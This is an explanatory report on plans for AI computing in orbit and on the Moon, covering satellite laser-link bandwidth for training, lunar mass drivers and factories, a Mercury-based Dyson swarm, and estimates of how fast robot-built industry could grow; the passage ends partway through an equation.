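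SpaceX was more cautious with investors. In its May filing, the company said the first computing satellites could launch as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites*, but it gave no date for reaching 100 GW a year. It also warned that the technology was unproven and might never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited by Via Satellite (2026).

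Musk nevertheless has a large personal incentive to aim higher. SpaceX will give him up to 302 million shares if it reaches 100 terawatts of computing a year outside Earth, a thousand times the goal in the filing. At 100 kW per ton, launching that much from Earth would take at least 5 million Starship flights a year.

Forethought thinks orbit will hold little of the world's AI computing before 2030, but that much of the computing companies add during the 2030s could go there. Nishball and colleagues think the first large orbital data centers could appear around 2030, even at a higher cost than on the ground. Both expect chip production to limit growth as well, since adding 100 GW a year would take about five times as many AI chips as the world now makes.

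Nvidia is already designing products for this market. It announced a computing module for space, the Space-1 Vera Rubin, in March 2026, nine months before the Kyber Galaxy rack.

Other companies also want to build constellations. Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos, has asked the FCC for permission to launch 51,600 computing satellites, and the startup Starcloud has applied to launch up to 88,000, according to the Secure World Foundation (2026). In China, the Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run one of Alibaba's language models in orbit.

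None of SpaceX's rivals has a rocket to match Starship. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tons, and one exploded on the launchpad in May 2026. The company has also shelved its work on a reusable upper stage. China's Long March 9, designed to carry 150 tons, is due to fly in 2030 at the earliest. SpaceX's rivals may therefore have to buy launches from SpaceX while competing with it to sell computing.

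## Training a model across satellites

The first orbital data centers will probably answer requests (inference) rather than train models. Requests don't depend on one another, so a satellite can handle each one alone if the model fits in its memory. A model with one trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. A rack of 72 GPUs could hold nearly three copies of it, even if each GPU had only the roughly 80 gigabytes of an H100. During training, by contrast, all the copies of the model have to exchange corrections after every step. Forethought expects the limited bandwidth between satellites to restrict orbital data centers to inference, at least early on.

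Companies also split some inference across racks to keep their chips busier. Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space*, calculated how two common ways of splitting it would work over laser links.

In the first, one rack processes the prompt and sends its intermediate results to another rack, which generates the answer. For prompts of 8,000–32,000 tokens, these results total 3–13 gigabytes, sent once per request. At 100 gigabits per second, the transfer takes up 24–31% of the wait for the first token, but at 800 gigabits per second, only 4–6%. Distance hardly matters, since moving the satellites from 300 meters to 1,000 km apart adds about 3 milliseconds.

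The second method splits every layer of the model between racks, so each token requires a round trip between racks for every layer. With satellites 100 km apart, travel time alone would add 63 milliseconds per token for a model with 94 layers, limiting each user to 16 tokens per second. To generate 100 tokens per second and spend only a tenth of the time on communication, the satellites would have to be within 1–3 km of each other.

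Users on the ground also wait for the signal to reach orbit and return, which Troch and colleagues estimate takes 5–80 milliseconds, depending on where the user is. A person chatting with a model wouldn't notice, but if an AI agent called a program on Earth 100 times in a row, the delays could add up to 8 seconds.

### A trillion parameters over a laser link

The gradient-exchange formula gives 2 × 1 trillion × 2 bytes, or 4 terabytes (32 terabits), as the amount of data each copy of a trillion-parameter model has to receive per training step.

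| Connection | Speed in one direction | Time to receive 32 terabits |
|---|---|---|
| One Starlink laser link | 100 gigabits per second | 320 seconds |
| One link at the speed of Google's laboratory test | 800 gigabits per second | 40 seconds |
| Two such links | 1.6 terabits per second | 20 seconds |
| Google's target for one link | About 10 terabits per second | 3.2 seconds |
| 72 chips in a data center on Earth, at 400 gigabits each | 29 terabits per second | 1.1 seconds |

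Google's figure of 1.6 terabits per second for its test link is the total for both directions. The last row is based on Google's data centers on Earth, where each TPU has links of hundreds of gigabits per second.

These times matter less the longer the chips spend calculating each step. With a batch of 63 million tokens, the largest DeepSeek used for V3, one step takes 6 × 1 trillion × 63 million operations, or 3.8e20 FLOP. A modern 120 kW rack can do about 5e17 FLOP per second (van Berkel 2026, *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*). At 40% of that speed, 81 satellites with one rack each would finish the calculation in 23 seconds. In 100 days they could do 1.4e26 FLOP, about as much as a recent frontier training run.

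Over Starlink's present links, the exchange would take 14 times as long as the calculation, and the chips would be idle more than 90% of the time. At 10 terabits per second, the exchange would lengthen each step by only 14%. These figures assume that each satellite holds a full copy of the model and that the chips stop calculating during the exchange.

Training is harder to spread across larger constellations, because adding copies of the model shortens the calculation but not the exchange. With 8,000 satellites, or about 1 GW, the calculation takes 0.24 seconds, and the exchange would take 13 times as long even over a 10-terabit link. Batches of 1.1 billion tokens, if they work, would lengthen the calculation to about 4 seconds. Model size doesn't affect the ratio of exchange time to calculation time, since a bigger model lengthens both by the same factor.

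Van Berkel concludes that frontier training in orbit is unlikely to compete with training on Earth, partly because of how the satellites would be connected. A data center on Earth has enough switches and cables for every rack in one half to send data to the other half at the same time, which takes at least 4,000 separate paths for 8,000 racks. If each satellite has laser links only to its neighbors, 8,000 satellites have about 89 paths between halves when arranged in a flat grid, and 400 when arranged in a cube.

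The shortage of paths affects gradient exchange less than other traffic, because satellites can pass the data from neighbor to neighbor. It would be most harmful if a developer also split each copy of the model across many satellites. Communication slows training on the ground, too. In a performance model that van Berkel cites, it took up 20–50% of the training time for GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, depending on the generation of GPU.

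### Sending less data

Developers can compress the gradients by sending them as 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. This would cut the data exchanged from 32 to 8 terabits, but rounding errors could slow training.

Exchanging updates less often saves much more time. If the satellites used a method like DiLoCo and synchronized every 100 steps, each exchange over a Starlink link would take 320 seconds, or an average of 3.2 seconds per step. Using 4-bit numbers as well would cut the average to 0.8 seconds, which is small compared with the 23 seconds the 81-satellite cluster spends calculating each step.

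The evidence that models can be trained with reduced communication comes from much smaller models. Google trained its 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second. At the same number of steps per second, a trillion-parameter model would need about 170–420 gigabits per second, which is more than a Starlink link carries but within the capacity of Google's laboratory link. Nobody has yet shown that the larger model would learn as well. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention reduced communication only as a way to tolerate network faults, and they designed their links for the full 10 terabits per second.

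Reinforcement learning may be done in orbit before the rest of training is. Satellites could generate attempts at a task, which is ordinary inference, and send the results to a data center on Earth that updates the model. The satellites would periodically need the new parameters. A full set for the trillion-parameter model is 16 terabits, which takes 160 seconds to send at 100 gigabits per second.

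### Spread-out constellations

In a spread-out constellation, satellites follow one another around an orbit, 100–1,000 km apart. A ring at an altitude of 650 km has room for 441 satellites spaced 100 km apart. SpaceX's satellites will orbit too far apart to share processing effectively, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026).

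Long links are slow because a laser beam spreads out as it travels. After 5,000 km, the beam from a telescope 10 cm wide is at least 190 meters wide, and an identical telescope at the other end receives at most 1.6 millionths of a watt. The fast transceivers used in data centers on Earth need about 150 times that much light to run 24 channels on different wavelengths. Halving the distance quadruples the light received, so shorter links can carry far more data.

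Google calculates, though, that all 24 channels would work at distances of up to about 300 km, giving nearly 10 terabits per second. A ring of satellites 100 km apart could therefore have fast links in principle. But Troch and colleagues warn that even 800 gigabits per second may be unrealistic over longer distances. The verdict on SpaceX's constellation fits Starlink's current 100-gigabit links, but a spread-out constellation with better lasers might be able to train a model if its satellites exchanged data infrequently.

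### Google's tight cluster

Project Suncatcher's 81 satellites would fly at an altitude of 650 km, only 100–200 meters from their neighbors. At this range, more light arrives than a link requires, so one telescope can be divided into several smaller ones, each with its own beam. A 10 cm opening has room for four beams at 1.25 km and 16 at 320 meters. So far Google has tested only one short link on a laboratory bench, at 800 gigabits per second in each direction.

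The satellites don't need constant thrust to stay together, because their slightly different orbits all take the same time to complete. The cluster fills an ellipse 2 km long and 1 km high, and it changes shape twice per orbit as the satellites move within it. The Earth's bulge gradually pulls this pattern apart. In Agüera y Arcas and colleagues' simulation, a small change to the ellipse's proportions reduced the drift to less than 3 meters per second per year for each kilometer from the center. Thrusters would have to correct the rest, and machine-learning software would keep the satellites from colliding.

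The number of satellites that fit in a cluster grows with the square of its radius, so a cluster of 8,000 at the same spacing would need a radius of about 10 km. Van Berkel points out that 8,000 satellites would have to keep 32,000–48,000 laser beams on target. A failed satellite would leave a gap in the network, and debris from a collision could hit neighboring satellites.

Planet Labs, which operates imaging satellites, helped Google build the test satellite that launched on October 1, 2026, with four TPUs on board. Four weeks later, Google received a haiku from the satellite, generated by Gemma 4, one of Google's open models. *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) calls it the first AI response from a data-center-class TPU in orbit. The satellite then generated limericks and reports on the condition of its own systems, according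 to *Google gets its first AI response from orbit* (Mediasat, 2026).

The satellite generates about 1 kW, enough to run one TPU at a time for around 20 minutes, according to Business Today's *Google’s AI satellite sends first poem from space using onboard chip*, while Information Age's *Pings in space* says the satellite has to pause every 15 minutes to shed heat. The result shows that the chip survived the launch and works in orbit, but it doesn't test the laser links or formation flying that distinguish Suncatcher from its rivals. If the chips hold up against heat and radiation, Google plans to launch two satellites with a laser link between them in 2027.

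### Stations assembled in orbit

Starcloud's long-term design joins computing modules into one station, so that ordinary cables can connect them instead of lasers between satellites. Its white paper describes a 5 GW station with solar panels and radiators about 4 km on each side. That size is about right for the power, since panels producing 299 watts per square meter would need to cover almost 17 square kilometers to generate 5 GW. But the International Space Station, the largest structure ever assembled in orbit, is only 109 meters across.

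Agüera y Arcas and colleagues prefer separate satellites partly because astronauts or robots would have to assemble such a station. A large structure would also need extra mass for strength and have more trouble avoiding collisions, and they think a fleet of smaller satellites would be easier to expand. The US Government Accountability Office similarly found in April 2026 that large orbital data centers would need bigger solar arrays than anyone has launched and assembled, according to UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For now, Starcloud plans to run inference on individual satellites.

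Bargatin and colleagues propose a tethered chain of computers, which is another way to build one large structure. The University of Pennsylvania's *Powering AI from Space, at Scale* says the time needed to move training data to and from Earth would likely rule out training in orbit. For text, this objection looks weak. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 20 trillion tokens, or about 80 terabytes at 4 bytes each. NASA demonstrated a laser link between orbit and the ground at 200 gigabits per second in 2023. At that speed, sending the whole dataset would take less than an hour, spread over about ten passes above a ground station. The operator could also load the data before launch. Video would take far longer to send, but the satellites would exchange gradients in orbit, without using the ground link.

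### Training inside one satellite

A satellite large enough to hold the whole training run would avoid the problem, because its chips could communicate over short cables. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* describes a panel design in which copper wires carry 800 gigabits per second over half a meter.

The first satellites that companies plan to launch are much too small for a frontier training run. One 120 kW rack running at 40% of its peak speed would do 1.7e24 FLOP in 100 days, about 4% of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A run of 1e26 FLOP would take the rack 16 years, but the satellite lasts only five. A single satellite could train small models or adapt an existing model to a new task.

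Finishing 1e26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 58 racks, or 7 MW. That is within the 2–20 MW range of the tether design but far more power than any spacecraft yet built can supply. Frontier training runs have been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest would be 16 times as big two years later, and the operator would have to connect several satellites to train it.

### Models run in orbit so far

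Satellites have used small AI systems for years to detect clouds in images or plan their own operations, as Li and colleagues describe. More recently, satellites have also run language models. Starcloud ran a version of Gemma on the H100 it launched in 2025, and China's Three-Body constellation ran Alibaba's Qwen3. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Gemma 3 on the YAM-9 satellite to analyze images from its camera, according to AInauten, an AI news site.

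Public accounts mostly give the model's family and not its size, but chip memory roughly limits how large it can be. At 2 bytes per parameter, an H100 can hold about 40 billion parameters, and Google's Trillium TPU, with 32 gigabytes, can hold about 16 billion. A trillion-parameter model is at least 25 times larger than what fits on either chip.

In December 2025 Starcloud said it had also used its H100 in orbit to train NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, on the works of Shakespeare. NanoGPT's standard Shakespeare version has only about 10 million parameters. The training ran on one chip, so it required no communication between satellites.

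### What a first demonstration would have to show

A serious demonstration would train one model across several satellites and compare it with the same model trained on Earth. The laser links would have to run at hundreds of gigabits per second for weeks while the satellites moved relative to each other. The operator would need to report what share of the time the chips spent calculating, and show that training could continue after a satellite dropped out or a particle corrupted a result.

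Google's 2027 pair of satellites could attempt a small training run. A model with 1 billion parameters needs about 1.2e20 FLOP of training, which two chips as fast as an H100 could finish in less than two days. This would be a useful first, but an easy test of the link between the satellites. With batches of 1 million tokens, each step would take 7.5 seconds to calculate, and exchanging the results at 800 gigabits per second would take 0.04 seconds. Even Starlink's present links would add only about 4% to the time per step.

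Two satellites with a full rack each would be much harder to keep busy. They would finish the same calculation in 0.015 seconds, so the exchange at 800 gigabits per second would take nearly three times as long as the calculation. Musk expects to launch the first Starmind satellites as early as the third quarter of 2027, according to UA.News.

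## Lunar factories and mass drivers

The goal in Musk's share award is to launch 100 terawatts (TW) of computing a year. Doing this from Earth would take at least 5 million Starship flights annually. SpaceX therefore wants to build most of each satellite on the Moon and launch it with a mass driver, an electromagnetic track that replaces a rocket.

The electricity for AI would come from solar panels on the satellites that the mass driver launches. The driver and the factories would use power too, and would need their own supply on the lunar surface. "A petawatt from the Moon" therefore means the total power (1,000 TW) that the satellites would generate in space once all of them are built and launched.

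### How the track works

A mass driver is a long row of wire coils. The load rides in a carrier called a bucket, which has its own coil. As the bucket reaches each coil on the track, a switch releases a pulse of stored electricity, and the magnetic field pushes the bucket forward. The timing has to be precise because a badly timed pulse would slow the bucket.

The bucket doesn't need to touch the track. As it moves, its magnetic field creates currents in the metal guideway that push the bucket back whenever it drifts off center. At the end of the track, the bucket releases its load. Other coils brake the empty bucket, recover some of its energy and send it back to the start.

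Mass drivers suit the Moon because it has no air to slow the load, and escaping its gravity takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to escape Earth's. A mass driver differs from a railgun, though news reports often confuse the two. A railgun passes current through the projectile by sliding contact, which wears out the rails.

### From Clarke to SpaceX

In 1950 the British writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon to supply spacecraft with fuel. The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill took up the idea in 1974. He planned to launch baseball-sized lumps of lunar ore as raw material for space colonies and solar power satellites, according to David in *Elon Musk wants to put a satellite catapult on the moon*.

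O'Neill, Henry Kolm of MIT and a group of students built the first mass driver prototype in 1976–77 for about $2,000. It had about 20 coils and reached 40 meters per second, accelerating at 33 times Earth's gravity. Later prototypes suggested that a track only 160 meters long could throw ore off the Moon. The team believed that a driver several kilometers long could deliver 600,000 tons a year to one of the Lagrange points, where an object keeps its position relative to the Earth and the Moon. Because the ore couldn't be steered in flight, the engineer Thomas Heppenheimer proposed a cone-shaped catcher in 1978 to stop it.

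Nobody had a use for that much material in space or built a full-size driver. General Atomics makes the electromagnetic catapult on the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford. In 2023 Robert Peterkin of General Atomics urged the US government to develop that catapult into a lunar launcher, a project for which his company would be an obvious candidate.

Musk revived the idea in February 2026. He told xAI's staff that SpaceX could launch 100–200 gigawatts (GW) a year from Earth and eventually 1 terawatt (TW), but that going "beyond a mere terawatt" would require the Moon. In a memo that month he said lunar factories and a mass driver could put 500–1,000 TW of AI satellites a year into deep space. According to The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania*, he gave no schedule for these plans beyond saying that a lunar city might be possible in less than ten years.

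SpaceX's stock market filing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is vaguer. It lists the mass driver as something the company intends to build and says a lunar presence will allow "terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth." In June Musk spoke of another thousandfold increase, which would again mean a petawatt. SpaceQ reports that SpaceX expects to reach a rate of 1 GW a year in late 2027 and then increase it tenfold annually. Taken literally, that schedule would bring the company to 1 TW a year in 2030 and 1 petawatt a year in 2033. By comparison, NASA plans to start making its own lunar outpost livable only after 2032.

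### Launching takes little energy

An object needs a speed of about 2.4 km per second to escape the Moon. Two formulas give the energy and the length of the track:

*energy per kilogram = ½ × speed²*

*track length = speed² ÷ (2 × acceleration)*

The energy comes to about 2.8 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram, or 0.8 kilowatt-hours. The length depends on how much acceleration the load can stand:

| Acceleration | Track length | Suitable load |
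|---|---|---|
| 3 g | 96 km | People |
| 10 g | 29 km | Ordinary satellites, folded up |
| 100 g | 2.9 km | Reinforced satellites |
| 1,800 g | 160 meters | Ore or metal |
| 10,000 g | 29 meters | Solid shells |

The longer a mass driver's track, the less acceleration its satellites have to withstand. Thubron objects in *Elon Musk wants to launch AI satellites from the Moon* that they would have to withstand 10,000 g or more, but that is true only if the track is about as long as a swimming pool. On a track long enough to reduce the acceleration to 100 g, the chips should survive, since the electronics in guided artillery shells endure far more. Folded solar panels and radiators full of coolant are more fragile, so SpaceX would have to strengthen them or build an even longer track.

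A lunar mass driver that launched a million tons a year would need an average of 90 megawatts (MW) before losses, less than a tenth of what the largest AI data center draws. But the power would have to come in bursts. Launching a 2-ton satellite, about the weight of SpaceX's AI1, would take 5,700 megajoules (MJ) in 2.4 seconds, compared with about 120 MJ per launch for the electromagnetic catapult on the aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford. The track would be delivering nearly 5 gigawatts (GW) when it released the satellite.

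A petawatt of satellites would weigh ten billion tons at 100 watts per kilogram, the figure in SpaceX's application to the FCC. Launching them over ten years would take about 90 GW, again before losses. With 2-ton satellites, that means 16 launches a second, which would require at least 40 tracks if each handled one satellite at a time. In constant sunlight, each satellite would take about eight hours to generate the energy used to launch it.

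### What lunar soil can supply

Lunar soil is crushed rock. By weight it is roughly 40–45% oxygen, 20% silicon and 5–15% aluminum, depending on the region, with smaller amounts of iron, calcium, magnesium and titanium. Solar arrays, radiators and frames are the heaviest parts of a satellite, and factories could make much of them from silicon, aluminum and glass. The oxygen could be used in rocket propellant.

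Jaret Matthews, whose company Astrolab builds lunar rovers, says minerals are about as abundant on the Moon as on Earth (Gerut, 2026, *‘Pure insanity’*). That is roughly true of the metals in ordinary rock, but lunar soil contains only traces of carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen, which industry on Earth depends on. Aluminum smelters use carbon electrodes, and most makers of solar-grade silicon purify it with hydrogen and chlorine. The lightweight radiators in Forethought's designs are made of carbon fiber.

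Ice near the Moon's poles could supply hydrogen, and aluminum wire could replace copper. Engineers could also melt the soil at about 1,600°C and pass a current through it, which separates the oxygen from the metals without using up carbon. Blue Origin said in 2023 that it had used this kind of process to make solar cells from simulated lunar soil.

Refining takes far more energy than launching. Separating aluminum or silicon from oxygen requires at least 31 MJ per kilogram, 11 times the launch energy. Aluminum smelters on Earth use about 50 MJ, and solar-grade silicon takes around 200. If satellites fall somewhere in that range, SpaceX's and Musk's targets would require:

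| New computing per year | Weight of satellites | Launch power | Refining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GW, SpaceX's goal for launches from Earth | 1 million tons | 90 MW | 1.6–6.3 GW |
| 1 TW, the scale in its lunar plan | 10 million tons | 0.9 GW | 16–63 GW |
| 100 TW, Musk's share award | 1 billion tons | 90 GW | 1.6–6.3 TW |
| 1,000 TW, the top of Musk's range | 10 billion tons | 900 GW | 16–63 TW |

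Neither energy nor soil is a fundamental obstacle to building a petawatt of satellites on the Moon, even though the whole world generates an average of only about 3.5 TW of electricity. A satellite producing 100 watts per kilogram would take 6 to 23 days to generate the energy used to refine its materials. If each kilogram of satellite takes 3 kg of soil, building a petawatt of them would use up the top meter of soil across about 19,000 square kilometers, or 0.05% of the Moon's surface.

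The difficulty is the amount of manufacturing. A billion tons a year is about half of the world's steel output, and most of it would have to be finished solar arrays and radiators. The panels alone would cover some 330,000 square kilometers a year, nearly the area of Germany. (That is 3.3 square kilometers per gigawatt. Boon Ooi, an engineering professor quoted by Goldman (2026), in *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space*, gives roughly one, which is too low for ordinary silicon cells.)

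### The two-week night

Most places on the Moon have two weeks of sunlight followed by two weeks of darkness. A refinery drawing 1 GW would use about 350 gigawatt-hours in one night. Storing that much energy would take 1.4 million tons of batteries at 250 watt-hours per kilogram. Peterkin expects Starship to land 100 tons per trip, so delivering the batteries would take 14,000 trips.

Jim Cantrell, SpaceX's first vice president of business development, thinks lunar factories will "have to somehow have nuclear power." Kovac reports in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* that NASA wants a reactor at its base by 2032. In 2025, NASA asked companies to design a lunar reactor that would produce about 100 kilowatts. A 1-gigawatt refinery would need about 10,000 of these reactors.

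Factories could shut down at night instead, but they would then need about twice as many machines for the same output. A few ridges near the poles are in sunlight most of the time, though they have little room for industry. Satellites could also beam power down. NASA is paying companies to develop wireless power transfer for the Moon (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*).

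O'Neill's plan largely avoids the problem by launching raw soil into space, where factories can refine it in constant sunlight. Launching 3 kg of soil for each kilogram of product would take only 8.5 MJ, much less than refining takes, and the track can be short because soil can withstand an acceleration of 1,800 g. But the plan would require catching the soil and running heavy industry in weightlessness, which nobody has done. SpaceX plans to launch finished satellites, so it needs a much bigger industry on the lunar surface than O'Neill's plan does.

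### What has to land first

SpaceX hasn't said how much equipment it would have to land before production could start. A rough estimate for a first plant, making 10,000 tons of satellite parts a year (enough for 1 GW), could look like this:

| Equipment | Assumption | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mining, refining and assembly machines | Each makes 1–10 times its own weight a year | 1,000–10,000 tons |
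| Solar power | 100 MJ per kg of product, daytime only, arrays like Starlink V3's | 700 tons |
| Mass driver | 2.9 km of track at half a ton per meter, energy storage at 10 kilojoules per kg | 2,000 tons |
| Total | | 3,700–12,700 tons |

Delivering that mass would take 37 to 127 Starship landings at 100 tons each. If each landing also needs ten tanker flights to refuel the Ship in Earth orbit, the total is 400–1,400 flights. At Forethought's cost of about $14 million per flight with tenfold reuse, transport alone would cost $6–20 billion. By comparison, the contracts that NASA opened to SpaceX and seven other companies in November 2026 are worth up to $10 billion over a decade.

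SpaceX could launch the same 10,000 tons of satellites from Earth in about 67 flights a year. The lunar plant would have to run for 6 to 21 years before it saved as many flights as it had used, so it makes sense only if it helps to build bigger plants.

A 1980 NASA study designed a 100-ton lunar "seed" factory that would copy itself in a year. If it doubled every year for 20 years, 100 tons of machinery would become about 100 million tons. If those machines made ten times their own weight each year, they could produce the billion tons of satellites needed for 100 TW. But any parts the factory couldn't make would limit this growth. If 5% of its weight had to come from Earth, such as electronics, seals and precision bearings, SpaceX would have to land 5 million tons, or 50,000 cargoes of 100 tons each.

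### The chips still come from Earth

SpaceX plans to ship chips from Earth, at least at first, which makes sense as far as weight is concerned. A 12-inch wafer weighs about 128 grams, so the 354,000 wafers needed for a gigawatt of AI computing weigh 45 tons, less than half a percent of the satellites' 10,000 tons. Boards, connectors and packaging would add to that, but even if they made the total ten times heavier, making the rest of the satellites on the Moon could cut the weight launched from Earth to about a twentieth.

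Musk has named three requirements for growth, according to a transcript in The Singju Post: launch capacity, solar power with radiators, and chips. The lunar plan helps with the first two, but the chips would still have to be made. Nishball and colleagues call chip production a "universal" constraint because it limits computing equally on Earth and in space. Making enough chips for a terawatt of computing a year would take about 30 factories the size of Terafab, and a petawatt a year would take more than 29,000.

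Chips would be harder to make on the Moon than any other part of the satellite, because chip factories use large amounts of ultrapure water and hundreds of specialized chemicals.

### Engineers' objections

Lunar dust is jagged and electrically charged. Matthews, who worked at NASA and SpaceX before founding Astrolab, says it leaps onto solar arrays and reduces their output. He also says temperatures range from about −180°C to above 100°C, sometimes across a single machine.

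Matthews and Cantrell expect robots to do all the work, because human crews would cost too much and face too much danger. Cantrell says robots need only electricity and a little lubrication. That seems optimistic, because the dust that damages solar arrays would also wear down the robots' joints, which other robots would have to repair.

Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, thinks a lunar factory would probably make economic sense. He told Kovac that the most expensive part of a launch is the fuel for leaving the Earth's atmosphere, but fuel is a small part of today's launch price. If Starship comes close to Forethought's floor of $13 per kilogram, the Moon's cost advantage mostly disappears, and the best remaining reason to go there is to launch more mass than rockets can carry.

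Robert Zubrin, a leading advocate of settling Mars, calls Musk's turn to the Moon "a huge mistake." He argues that the Moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city and doubts that data centers there or in orbit can compete with those on Earth. A satellite factory could operate with fewer local resources than a city if it kept receiving supplies, so Zubrin's doubts about cost are more relevant to the AI plan.

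Supporters also have doubts about the dates. Cantrell considers the factories feasible but isn't sure he will live to see them. Ryan Westerdahl, a former SpaceX engineer who now runs his own space company, says Musk is usually a few years too optimistic. In *SpaceX + xAI Merger, IPO, Data Centers and Moon Base*, the commentator Pueyo thinks lunar production will come far too late to affect the current AI race, and suspects that SpaceX timed the announcement around its stock offering.

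SpaceX warned investors that both its lunar projects and its orbital computing plans involve unproven technology, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). US law requires companies to disclose such risks, and disclosure protects them from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what SpaceX's engineers believe.

### Taking Mercury apart

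Musk said in his February memo that lunar satellites could harness "a non-trivial percentage of the sun's power." The Sun emits about 3.8e26 watts. Launching a petawatt of satellites from the Moon every year would take almost 4 billion years to reach 1% of that output. Factories would have to keep building more factories to reach it sooner.

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then researchers at Oxford University, worked out an extreme version in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). They wanted to know whether one civilization could send probes to every galaxy within reach, and calculated that the launches would take about six hours of the Sun's entire output. To capture that much energy, they proposed a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate collectors orbiting the Sun, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. The material would come from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and has weak gravity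 and almost no atmosphere. The process would work like this:

1. Robots install one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury.
2. A tenth of the power goes into lifting material off the planet.
3. Automated factories turn half of the material into collectors, which are in orbit five years after the mining.
4. The new collectors send power back to Mercury, and mining speeds up.

Armstrong and Sandberg found that this would take Mercury apart in 31 years, with most of the material leaving in the last four. The collectors would weigh about 3.9 kg per square meter and would be enough to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance. Growing from one square kilometer to that area takes about 55 doublings, or one every seven months on average. Growth can be that fast despite the five-year delay because sunlight near Mercury is so strong that each square meter of collector supplies enough energy in a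 year to lift the material for more than 100 others.

The calculation assumes that energy limits how fast the swarm grows and that the robots and factories can multiply fast enough to keep up. Nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself, even on Earth.

Heat would also slow the work down. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes about 1.8e30 joules. If half of that energy were used in the last four years and only 1% of that half ended up as heat on the surface, the surface would have to reach about 2,000 kelvin to radiate it away, hot enough to melt rock and most machinery. Spreading that final stage over 400 years would lower the temperature to about 640 kelvin, slightly cooler than Mercury's surface is now at midday. This makes 31 years a poor forecast for powering AI this way, although a few extra centuries would hardly affect an argument about colonizing other galaxies.

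## How fast robots could build more industry

The plans for lunar satellites and for taking Mercury apart both rely on factories that build more factories. That process could also start on Earth, where the mines, power plants and suppliers already exist. Today a company can buy more machines, but it can't manufacture people to run them. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that people therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment.

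If robots could do all physical work, the economy could turn far more of its output into new factories and the robots to run them. If each group of factories could build another like itself in a year, one group would become two after one year, four after two and about a thousand after ten, unless they ran short of energy, metal or some machine they couldn't make fast enough. Researchers call this an industrial explosion. The robots could also build chip factories and power plants. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* treats this feedback loop separately from better software and better chip designs.

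### From directed workers to robot factories

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers, who become more productive.
2. Robots take over the physical work, and factories multiply without people.
3. Nanotechnology, meaning very small machines, builds things faster than large machines can.

They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

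One estimate is that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5–2 times as much as the average one, and AI could watch each worker through a phone camera and give advice. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers by joining them. Taking the upper figure for individual workers, the combined gain is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, or roughly 10.

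This probably counts some gains twice, since a firm may be productive partly because it has good workers. It also assumes there would be enough machines and materials for twice as many workers. Binder uses a more cautious figure in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the article series with his detailed calculations. Manufacturing plants at the 90th percentile get about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close only part of that gap.

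For the robot stage, Davidson and Hadshar assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it. They estimate the doubling time in two ways:

- US manufacturers own about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022. At that rate, they need about two years to produce as much as they own. Better direction by AI could make this two to four times faster.
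- A robot working day and night as well as a very good worker would do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. New factories and rushed construction raise the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI engineers could halve it again.

Both methods give about a year or less. By comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

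The claim that robots could eventually double in days or weeks is much more speculative. In most industries, costs halve after one to ten doublings of production, and Davidson and Hadshar expect one to five for robots. Robots that cost half as much can multiply twice as fast. Taken literally, this means that if the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, an infinite number of doublings fits into six years.

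Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for a more sensible limit on doubling time. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But rats only have to make more rats, from food that other organisms have already produced, whereas an industrial economy has to refine ore and make the tools for every other machine. Their extrapolation from falling costs doesn't give a precise limit either, since the doubling time by the point when robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth would range from a few days on cautious assumptions to less than a second on aggressive ones.

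### The von Neumann growth rate

Binder's estimate of about a year uses much better data, taken from input-output tables. These list what each industry buys from every other, such as how many cents' worth of steel go into a dollar's worth of cars. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

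The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast such an economy could grow. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate it can sustain if it reinvests all its output and nobody consumes anything. Every dollar of output then has one of three uses:

*output = goods used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital*

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies this to all industries at once. If they all grow at the same rate λ, the equation becomes:

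*λBv = (I − A − D)v*

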